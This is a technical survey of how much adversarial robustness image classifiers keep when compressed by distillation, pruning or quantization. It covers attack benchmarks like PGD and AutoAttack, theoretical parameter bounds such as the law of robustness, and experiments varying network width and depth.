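# How Much Adversarial Robustness Survives Compression into Small Networks

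## Robust accuracy, small networks and three ways to compress

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the network misclassifies it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Networks trained in the normal way have almost no defence against such changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that a common network trained this way correctly labelled 94.65% of unaltered test images and 0.0% of images altered by a standard attack.

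Training can make a network robust to adversarial attacks, but the most robust networks are large, and phones, drones and cars often have room only for small ones. This raises the question of how much of a large network's robustness a small one can keep. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers attacked with small pixel changes, and the results may not carry over to text, speech or attacks that use stickers on road signs.

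### The attack and its limit

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The attacker can usually change each value by at most 8, a limit that papers write as $\epsilon = 8/255$. In symbols, the attacker replaces the image $x$ with $x+\delta$, where no entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in size. The attacker normally has full access to the network's weights. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered.

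Robust accuracy is low by the standards of ordinary image classification. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on a benchmark where the best clean accuracy is about 100%. Their scaling laws predict a plateau near 90%, and they estimate that people would level off at about the same point because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

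*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the limit of 8/255 allows unrealistically strong changes, since even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's generalize poorly to larger ones. These are good reasons not to treat a CIFAR-10 score as a measure of a real camera's safety, but they matter less when comparing a large and a small network under the same attack.

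### Training against the attack

The standard defence is adversarial training: at each step, perturb the training images so as to maximize the network's own loss, then update the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

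The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Each step changes every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the permitted range. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of size 2 (on the 0–255 scale), and the hardest test used twenty. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack.

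Some of the clean accuracy goes missing along the way, and TRADES, the other training method that recurs in this literature, makes that exchange adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple piece of bookkeeping. An image counts as a robust error either because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right but the image lies so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push it across. Robust error is therefore natural error plus boundary error. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

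$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far the prediction is from the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the predictions on the clean and the attacked image are. The weight $\beta$ (the paper writes $1/\lambda$) sets how much KL counts relative to CE. On one small network, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

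With $\beta = 6$ and a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Zi and colleagues, and Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), later used that network as a teacher to try to pass its robustness on to smaller ones.

### Why one network has several scores

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. The same TRADES network scores 56.61% under twenty-step PGD, 56.43% under a thousand steps and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

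Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's misses to two causes. One is its fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point. The other is the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability, the gradient the attack follows is

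$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network gives the correct class $y$ a probability $p_y$ near 1, every other $p_i$ is near 0, so the whole expression is close to zero and rounding can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the network's predictions.

AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The first is PGD with cross-entropy loss and a step size that adapts during the search. The second runs the same search with a loss that divides the correct class's lead by a gap between the top-ranked scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. On the TRADES network,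 adaptive PGD with cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 55.28%, and switching the loss reduced it to 53.10%, close to the final AutoAttack figure. That 2.18-point difference is far larger than the 0.18-point drop from increasing ordinary PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack is now the usual test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench* a public leaderboard that ranks models by their AutoAttack accuracy and is open to stronger attacks tailored to a particular defence. For properly trained networks, accuracy is often two to five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. That gap is as large as many of the differences between a teacher and its student,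 so one network's PGD score can't be meaningfully compared with another's AutoAttack score.

The very large drops have a different explanation, gradient masking. The network looks robust because attacks get no useful gradients from it, but the robustness disappears under a better attack. One defence that Croce and Hein tested scored 89.48% against adaptive PGD with cross-entropy and 0% when they changed the loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

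They also listed symptoms of masking. A one-step attack beats an iterative one, or an attack without access to gradients beats one with it. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. Allowing larger perturbations does not help the attacker, and even an attack with no limit on perturbation size falls short of 100% success. Any of these should arouse suspicion, but their absence is weaker evidence against masking than many papers have assumed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case of masking and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

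Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that training for longer, which rarely hurts in ordinary training, can reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and finished at 48.6%, although its fit to the attacked training images kept improving. This robust overfitting appeared at every network width they tried. They also found that plain adversarial training, stopped at its peak, matched the published result of TRADES, so part of the apparent advantage of better methods came from when training was stopped.

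Papers therefore often give two figures, one for the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from partway through training) and one for the last. For ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, Zi and colleagues report AutoAttack scores of 45.83% at the best checkpoint and 43.64% at the last. Comparing a rival method with the last checkpoint instead of the best therefore adds about two points to its apparent advantage. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score is also slightly improper, but Rice and colleagues found that it does little harm. Their score was 0.2 points lower when they selected on 1,000 held-out training images instead.

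### The networks and the routes to a smaller one

The same few architectures appear repeatedly. WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is ten times the standard width, is usually the large network. ResNet-18 is mid-sized, with 18 layers, and MobileNetV2 was designed for phones. The parameter and operation counts below come from Goldblum and colleagues, and storage is calculated at four bytes per parameter.

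| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Storage at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | 13.3 billion | 185 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 1.1 billion | 45 MB |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 187 million | 9 MB |

MobileNetV2 has about 5% of the large network's parameters but does only about 1.4% of its arithmetic, so how small it is in practice depends on whether the device is short of memory or compute. Operation counts also differ between papers. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists WideResNet-34-10 at 6.66 billion operations, half the figure above, probably because Goldblum and colleagues count multiplications and additions separately. This difference doesn't affect ratios taken within one paper.

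Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a finished one, the teacher. The target for each image is the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of a bare label. A picture of a cat might come with 70% cat, 20% dog and a little deer, which carries more information than "cat". In adversarial distillation the teacher is itself robust, and the student has to match it while under attack; the two best-known early methods, ARD and RSLAD, differ mainly in how much use they still make of the true labels. What distillation reduces is the architecture. The student can have any depth, width or design, so storage and arithmetic both fall. (An older technique called defensive distillation used a teacher and student of identical design. Its robustness turned out to be gradient masking, and later attacks broke it.)

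Pruning deletes part of a large network, typically the weights that seem to matter least, often with more training afterwards to recover lost performance. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, a pruned network is as deep as before and may run no faster. Deleting scattered individual weights saves storage, but most hardware still multiplies by the zeros left behind. The network does run faster if whole channels are deleted, because the remaining layers are smaller and still dense.

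Quantization keeps every weight but stores each in fewer bits, say 8 instead of 32. At 8 bits, WideResNet-34-10 takes up about 46 MB, roughly as much as ResNet-18 at full precision, but it still performs 13.3 billion operations per image. Those operations may run faster if the hardware supports low precision. Engineers can round the weights after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt. Because rounding has no useful gradient, gradient masking is a constant concern when attacking a low-precision network.

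### Measuring what survives

Let $T$ be the robust accuracy of the large network, $S$ that of the compressed network, and $B$ that of a network with the same small design adversarially trained without a teacher, all measured under the same attack. Retention, $S/T$, is the share of the large network's robust accuracy that survives compression. The gap, $T - S$, is the robust accuracy lost, in percentage points. The gain, $S - B$, is the improvement over adversarially training the small network without a teacher.

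These can disagree completely. The following numbers are invented; cases A and B share a dataset, and case C uses a harder one.

| Case | Teacher | Student | Small network alone | Retention | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48% | 46% | 96% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 70% | 52% | 46% | 74% | 18 | 6 |
| C | 20% | 14% | 13% | 70% | 6 | 1 |

From best to worst, the cases rank A, B, C by retention; A, C, B by gap; and B, A, C by gain. Case A does so well on retention and gap largely because its teacher is mediocre. The student from B is a better choice for a phone than the student from A, because it is more robust in absolute terms and gained more from its teacher. Case C has a small gap only because there was little robustness to lose.

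Retention is also misleading at the low end, because a useless network scores above zero. A network that gives the same answer for every picture has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equal classes, and no attack can lower that. Compared with a teacher at 53.08%, its retention is 19%.

Gain comes closest to measuring whether the large network was worth using, but it depends on the choice of baseline. For ResNet-18 without a teacher, Zi and colleagues report best-checkpoint AutoAttack scores of 45.83% with standard adversarial training and 49.23% with TRADES. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports 40.85% and 46.46% for the same two methods on the same architecture. A student scoring 50% would therefore show a gain of 9.2 points over the lowest of these baselines but only 0.8 over the highest. A trustworthy comparison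 uses the stronger baseline from the same paper, trained with the same stopping rule as the student.

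## What proofs say about the parameters robustness needs

Retention and gain describe students already trained, so when a small network scores badly, they don't show whether it is too small or whether a better training method, not yet found, would help. A proof about parameter counts could show this, because it would cover every possible setting of the weights, regardless of training method.

Several such proofs have appeared since 2021. They define robustness differently, and the parameter counts they give for ordinary image datasets range from a few thousand to more than $10^{100}$. Most of the difficulty is in working out which proofs apply to a real classifier.

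### The law of robustness

The best-known result uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. A function with a small constant is robust if its outputs for different classes are far apart.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how small this constant can be for a function that fits its training data. Their setting has $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, with labels that are partly random. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the label that remains once the input is known, and no function can have a lower mean squared error on fresh data. A function whose training error is lower than $\sigma^2$ must have memorized some of the noise. They proved that, with high probability, every function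 in a class with $p$ parameters whose training error is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $\tau$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Merely fitting $n$ points takes about $n$ parameters, because $n$ equations generally need $n$ unknowns. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the dimension takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, where $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$, a network with only $n$ parameters would have a constant of at least about $\sqrt{d} \approx 55$.

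The main assumption about the data is isoperimetry. For every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant. In other words, when $d$ is large, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. Suitably scaled Gaussians have this property, and so do uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which is a more natural picture of a dataset with several classes.

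The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the function has to fit them exactly.

1. Fix one function before seeing the data. Its values cluster around an average, so at least one of the outputs $+1$ and $-1$ is rare. By isoperimetry, a random point produces the rare output with probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$.
2. About half of the $n$ labels require the rare output. The chance that the function fits them all is therefore about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent.
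3. With $M$ functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most the sum of their individual chances, $\exp(\log M - nd/L^2)$. This step is the union bound. The result is tiny unless $\log M$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.
4. A network's weights vary continuously, so lay a fine grid over the possible weights and count the grid points. Their number is exponential in $p$, which makes $\log M$ roughly $p$. Rearranging gives $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

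Step 4 needs a limit on the size of the weights. Without one, a single number with enough digits could encode a whole function, and counting parameters would be meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer example with one free parameter that fits at least three quarters of the random labels. The limit is unnecessary for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for these networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. One version of the bound counts the distinct hyperplanes along which the function bends and ignores redundant hidden units, so deleting those units leaves the bound unchanged, which is encouraging for compression.

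The law is close to the best possible, since $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough. A function with this many parameters can store every training image with its label and place a smooth bump of the right height around each. This function fits the training set robustly and satisfies the law, but it is useless as a classifier because it outputs zero on any new image that is far from all the stored ones.

### Numbers for real datasets

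Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. Mądry and colleagues had seen robust accuracy on MNIST jump from roughly 10% to 90% at about $2\times10^5$ parameters and reach about 95% at $3\times10^6$. Using all 784 dimensions, $nd$ is $4.7\times10^7$, which is much too high because digits occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Published estimates of MNIST's effective dimension are slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allowed for an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and arrived at $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters.

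The MNIST results support the law only weakly. The law gives a minimum number of parameters, yet a network five times smaller than the bottom of the predicted range reached about 90% robust accuracy. The omitted constants could easily explain that, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. They judge the law's prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training point. However, that rule gives $6\times10^4$ parameters, only about a third of the size at which robust accuracy jumped, so the results hardly distinguish the two.

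For ImageNet, with 14 million larger photographs, the law would require $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while robust networks at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that good robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because the networks are too small. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) disagree in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. They dropped isoperimetry, allowed any data in a bounded region, and obtained a weaker minimum of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which leaves open the possibility that about $n$ parameters are enough. They also say that networks with $10^6$ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and that $10^7$ to $10^8$ are enough for ImageNet.

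A weaker bound under weaker assumptions doesn't refute the stronger one. The disagreement is about whether photographs behave like isoperimetric data, and in how many dimensions. The exact form of the assumption seems to matter little, because *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) obtained the same rate under a milder concentration condition, and also for data in which each sample depends on the one before. But some concentration is necessary to get the factor $d$.

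Whether the law restricts compression on CIFAR-10 also depends on the effective dimension. With $d = 3{,}072$, $nd$ is 154 million. Ignoring constants, the minimum Lipschitz constant is 1.8 for WideResNet-34-10 and 8.2 for MobileNetV2, which puts the small network at a serious disadvantage. If the effective dimension were 20, $nd$ would be 1 million and both networks would have more parameters than the law requires.

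### Distillation, pruning and the sparse version

Bubeck and Sellke claim that distillation offers no way round the law unless the original network is exponentially large. They base this on a second version of their theorem, for networks with $p$ weights of which at most $s$ are non-zero:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\,(\log p + \log A)}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of grid values that the proof allows for each weight. There are at most $p^s$ ways to choose which weights are non-zero and about $A^s$ ways to choose their values. The logarithm of their product is the expression under $nd$. The size of the original network enters only through $\log p$, which is about 18 for WideResNet-34-10.

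This describes a pruned network, where someone trains $p$ weights and keeps $s$ of them. It fits distillation less well, because a student has its own architecture and need not be a subnetwork of its teacher. The ordinary law is enough for students, with $p$ as the student's own parameter count. It holds for all weight settings at once, whether the weights were learned from labels or from a teacher. The claim about distillation is therefore right, but it follows more directly from the ordinary law than from their argument.

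The law only sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it rules out only a distilled student that is smoother than the best possible network of its size. Normal training may leave a small network far above that bound, in which case a teacher could make the student much more robust without contradicting the law.

The bound can be slightly looser for pruned networks. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) replaces the parameter count with an effective count, which is the number of remaining weights plus the information that the choice of weights carries about the training data. Keeping 5% of WideResNet-34-10's weights leaves 2.3 million, and the pattern of which weights remain can hold up to about 13 million bits. A network pruned after training may therefore have more capacity than a dense network with the same number of weights, but a pattern chosen without looking at the data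 adds none. In the paper's experiments, networks pruned with the help of training memorized more noisy examples than networks pruned at the start. The experiments did not include attacks, so they are evidence only about capacity. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a pattern that merely encoded the training data would loosen the bound without making the network smoother.

The union bound applies most directly to quantized networks, because a network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each can represent at most $2^{pb}$ functions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the law for finite sets of classifiers, which covers quantized networks. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, which suits classifiers better because rescaling the scores changes the Lipschitz constant but not the predictions.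 Under the paper's conditions, a classifier that fits the training data below the noise level can have a large average distance only if the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set is around $nd$.

Counted this way, storage sets the limit on capacity. WideResNet-34-10 at 8 bits takes up five times the space of MobileNetV2 at 32 bits, so it has five times the capacity. The theory gives no reason to prefer a few precise weights to many coarse ones at the same storage budget. If anything, coarse weights have the advantage, because digits too fine to affect the output don't increase the number of distinguishable functions.

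### Training images and new images

The law of robustness concerns the training set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, found that robust accuracy on new images needs vastly more parameters than robust accuracy on training images.

The proofs assume that points from different classes are at least some distance $\Delta$ apart, so that a robust classifier exists. For $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions, a ReLU network with about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithms, can classify every point correctly under any attack smaller than $\Delta/4$. The best lower bound they give is much smaller, of order $\sqrt{Nd}$. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 154 million and $\sqrt{Nd}$ is about 12,000.

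For new images, they proved that some datasets require a network whose size is exponential in $d$, even when a plane separates the two classes perfectly and a simple algorithm can find it. They start with a grid of points on a horizontal plane, with neighbours at least $\Delta$ apart. They move each point a tiny distance up or down at random and label it by the direction of the move. The plane classifies all the points correctly, but an attacker can easily push any of them across it. A robust network has to give the right label to the whole neighbourhood of each point, including the point's original position on the plane, so in effect it has to memorize a random label for every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, while the number of arbitrary labels a ReLU network can memorize is at most polynomial in its parameter count, so the network must be exponentially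 large. This remains true if the network is allowed a small share of errors.

With 784 pixels and $\Delta = 0.1$, the bound is around $10^{130}$ parameters. Networks with a few million parameters reach about 95% robust accuracy on MNIST, so MNIST is far from the worst case. The theorem also doesn't explain why a student falls behind its teacher, because a teacher like WideResNet-34-10 and a student like MobileNetV2 both have far fewer parameters than the bound requires.

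Li and colleagues' result for data on a $k$-dimensional surface is more relevant. The necessary size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, and a size exponential in $k \log d is enough. If $k$ is near 10, real networks may be within the range where extra parameters help. But the result again concerns the hardest data of that dimension, so it does not show how much robustness a particular photograph classifier would lose by shrinking.

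### How the cost grows with the size of the attack

A small perturbation limit should be cheaper to defend against than a large one. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the cost changes. They define the robustness ratio $\rho$ as the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. At $\rho = 0$ the network only has to memorize the points, and at $\rho = 1$ the regions it has to protect touch. To be able to memorize any dataset of $N$ points robustly, a fully connected ReLU network needs

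$$P=\Omega\Big(\big(\rho^2\min\{N,d\}+1\big)\,d+\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt N\Big)$$

parameters, where $\Omega$ means "at least of this order", with constants dropped.

For $N = 50{,}000$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the leading term is $0.25 \times 3{,}072 \times 3{,}072$, or about 2.4 million, and the remaining terms add only about 3,300. The total is close to MobileNetV2's 2.3 million parameters by coincidence, and it can't be used to judge whether MobileNetV2 is big enough for CIFAR-10. The formula leaves out constants, and it applies to fully connected networks, where every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every input value. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over three color channels have 432 weights but produce 16,384 outputs.

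The leading term also comes from an artificial dataset, which has one point at the origin and $d$ points with the opposite label, each one unit along a different axis. If the first layer has $m$ units, moving the input within some subspace of at least $d-m$ dimensions doesn't change the network's output. Such a movement can't lead from the protected region around the origin to the one around an axis point, because the two regions need different labels. But every subspace of this size passes within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of some axis point. Labelling both regions correctly therefore requires $\rho \le \sqrt{m/d}$, or $m \ge \rho^2 d$ units, each with $d$ weights.

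Kim and colleagues also give network sizes that are sufficient for any dataset. The table shows the results of applying both sets of formulas to CIFAR-10's dimensions, leaving out their constants and logarithms.

| Robustness ratio $\rho$ | Necessary parameters | Sufficient parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $7\times10^{-8}$ | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |
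| 0.9 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

In the first row, robustness requires no extra parameters. The construction projects the data into a few dimensions, divides that space into numbered cells, and memorizes a label for each occupied cell. If each protected region fits inside one cell, memorizing that cell's label also protects the region. This works when $\rho$ is at most $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$, about $7\times10^{-8}$ here, which is far too small to matter for images.

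At larger ratios, the gap between the columns is too wide to choose a network's size from the formulas. Part of the gap arises because Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros, while Li and colleagues count only non-zero weights and need about 154 million of them for ratios just below 0.5. The second count is more useful for a designer who can store sparse matrices efficiently.

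### From theorems to robust accuracy

Benchmarks of robust accuracy limit the change to each colour value (an $L_\infty$ limit), while the law of robustness uses Euclidean ($L_2$) distance. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74 in Euclidean distance. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a variant of their law holds for $L_\infty$ but did not prove it. Wu and colleagues' weaker law and Li and colleagues' bounds hold for both distances. Kim and colleagues found that $L_\infty$ limits can require more parameters. Once $\rho$ exceeds 0.5, the first layer needs $\min\{N-1, d\}$ units, which would mean 9.4 million weights at CIFAR-10's dimensions.

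The law also uses squared error, but *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) extends it to a broad family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

A harder problem is that the law links training error to smoothness but doesn't cover robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the three a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026) made a start on it in *Does Order Matter*, showing that a smooth function which has memorized noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. Smoothness keeps its robust training loss low, but no function can have a loss below the noise level on new data. The minimum Lipschitz constant they derive from this is of order $n^{1/d}$, which is barely above 1 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can't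 be used to predict a small network's robust accuracy from its size.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied two models simple enough to analyse exactly. The random-features model, which has a random first layer and trains only the second, is not robust at any size for a wide class of activations. The other model approximates a network by its linear behaviour around the starting weights, and with a symmetric activation it becomes robust once it has about $nd$ parameters. Two networks of the same size can therefore differ greatly in robustness because of how they are built and trained, which leaves room for distillation to improve robustness without adding parameters.

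Finally, the law applies only to networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training earlier could avoid this limit, and they cite Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping as support. Distillation may also avoid it. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If a teacher gives a mislabelled image sensible probabilities, a student can match the teacher closely without fitting the wrong label. The law would then not limit how smooth that student could be, though it would still limit a network of the same size that had memorized the labels.

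## Experiments that vary network size

The proofs do not establish how much robustness real networks lose as they shrink. Experiments can measure this directly by training one architecture at several sizes with the same method and settings, then attacking every version in the same way. Larger networks have usually been more robust in these experiments. The size of their advantage depends on whether the training settings suit each network and how strong the attack is.

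### Early experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, varied the size of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by multiplying the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each size they trained one network normally and one adversarially. Accuracy on clean images rose with size, so they measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. This ratio peaked at an intermediate size for normally trained networks but kept rising for adversarially trained ones, and was close to 1 against one-step attacks at twice the normal size.

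These networks were robust only to weak attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained them against a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. With changes of up to 8 per colour value, the adversarially trained network of normal size had 74.5% accuracy under that attack. Under an iterative attack, which takes many small steps, it had only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a normally trained network. Robustness to iterative attacks also tended to rise with size, with some exceptions. Training against iterative attacks brought no benefit, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that such training might need much larger networks.

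Mądry and colleagues made such training work the following year, on smaller images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and they kept doubling its size. Small networks that classified digits accurately after normal training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

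The loss function helps explain this. A network that assigns 10% probability to each of the ten digits has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and no attack can raise it. A network that is right about clean images but confidently wrong about attacked ones has a higher loss on the attacked images. Training only on attacked images therefore favours the constant prediction until the network can resist the attack on a good share of them.

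Mądry and colleagues explained geometrically why robust networks need more capacity. A straight line may separate two classes of points and still cut through the boxes of permitted changes around some of them. A robust boundary has to go around all the boxes, which makes it more complicated. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell as capacity rose, but on CIFAR-10 they compared only two sizes, a standard ResNet and a version ten times as wide.

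### Depth and width

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues varied depth and width separately. They trained twelve sizes of WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and tested them with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
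|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

The largest network has about 262 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as the smallest, which has 36 million, and it scored 2.44 points higher. Ten training runs of the smallest network varied by about 0.23 points, so many differences between neighbouring cells could be noise, but the overall trend is too large to be noise.

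Adding depth seems to be a better use of parameters than adding width. The 46-layer network of width 15 and the 28-layer network of width 20 both have about 147 million parameters and take about the same time to train, but the deeper one scored 0.96 points higher. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, the deeper network's lead was 0.66 points. Their smallest network is 16 times the size of MobileNetV2, so this result may not apply to networks designed for phones.

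Changes to training helped as much as increasing network size, or more. The additional images raised the smallest network from 50.80% to 58.41%, three times the gain from the whole range of sizes. Testing with a running average of the weights, instead of their final values, raised the same 50.80% baseline to 52.31%, slightly more than adding 18 layers did, without making the finished network larger.

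### Wider networks need different settings

Using the same settings at every size can favour some sizes over others. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* by splitting robust accuracy into two parts. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted change alters the prediction. They called the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. The networks that gave the same answer for every digit were perfectly stable by this measure, even though they were useless.

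Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of widths 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes predictions that change under attack. At the usual $\beta = 6$, going from width 1 to width 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.26% to 84.90% but lowered stability from 69.33% to 67.25%. The width-10 network was slightly less robust than the width-5 network. They then tried larger values of $\beta$, with the following results under twenty-step PGD.

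| Width | Parameters (approx.) | Robust accuracy at $\beta=6$ | Best $\beta$ | Robust accuracy at best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 million | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 46 million | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

With a suitable weight for each network, the widest is again the most robust, and its lead over the narrowest grows from 6.4 to 8.4 points. Wu and colleagues found a larger effect when they added a similar weight to standard adversarial training. The widest network's lead over the narrowest grew from 2.1 points at the standard setting to 6.5 points when each network had its best setting. The widest network did best at the largest setting they tried, so an even larger one might increase its lead.

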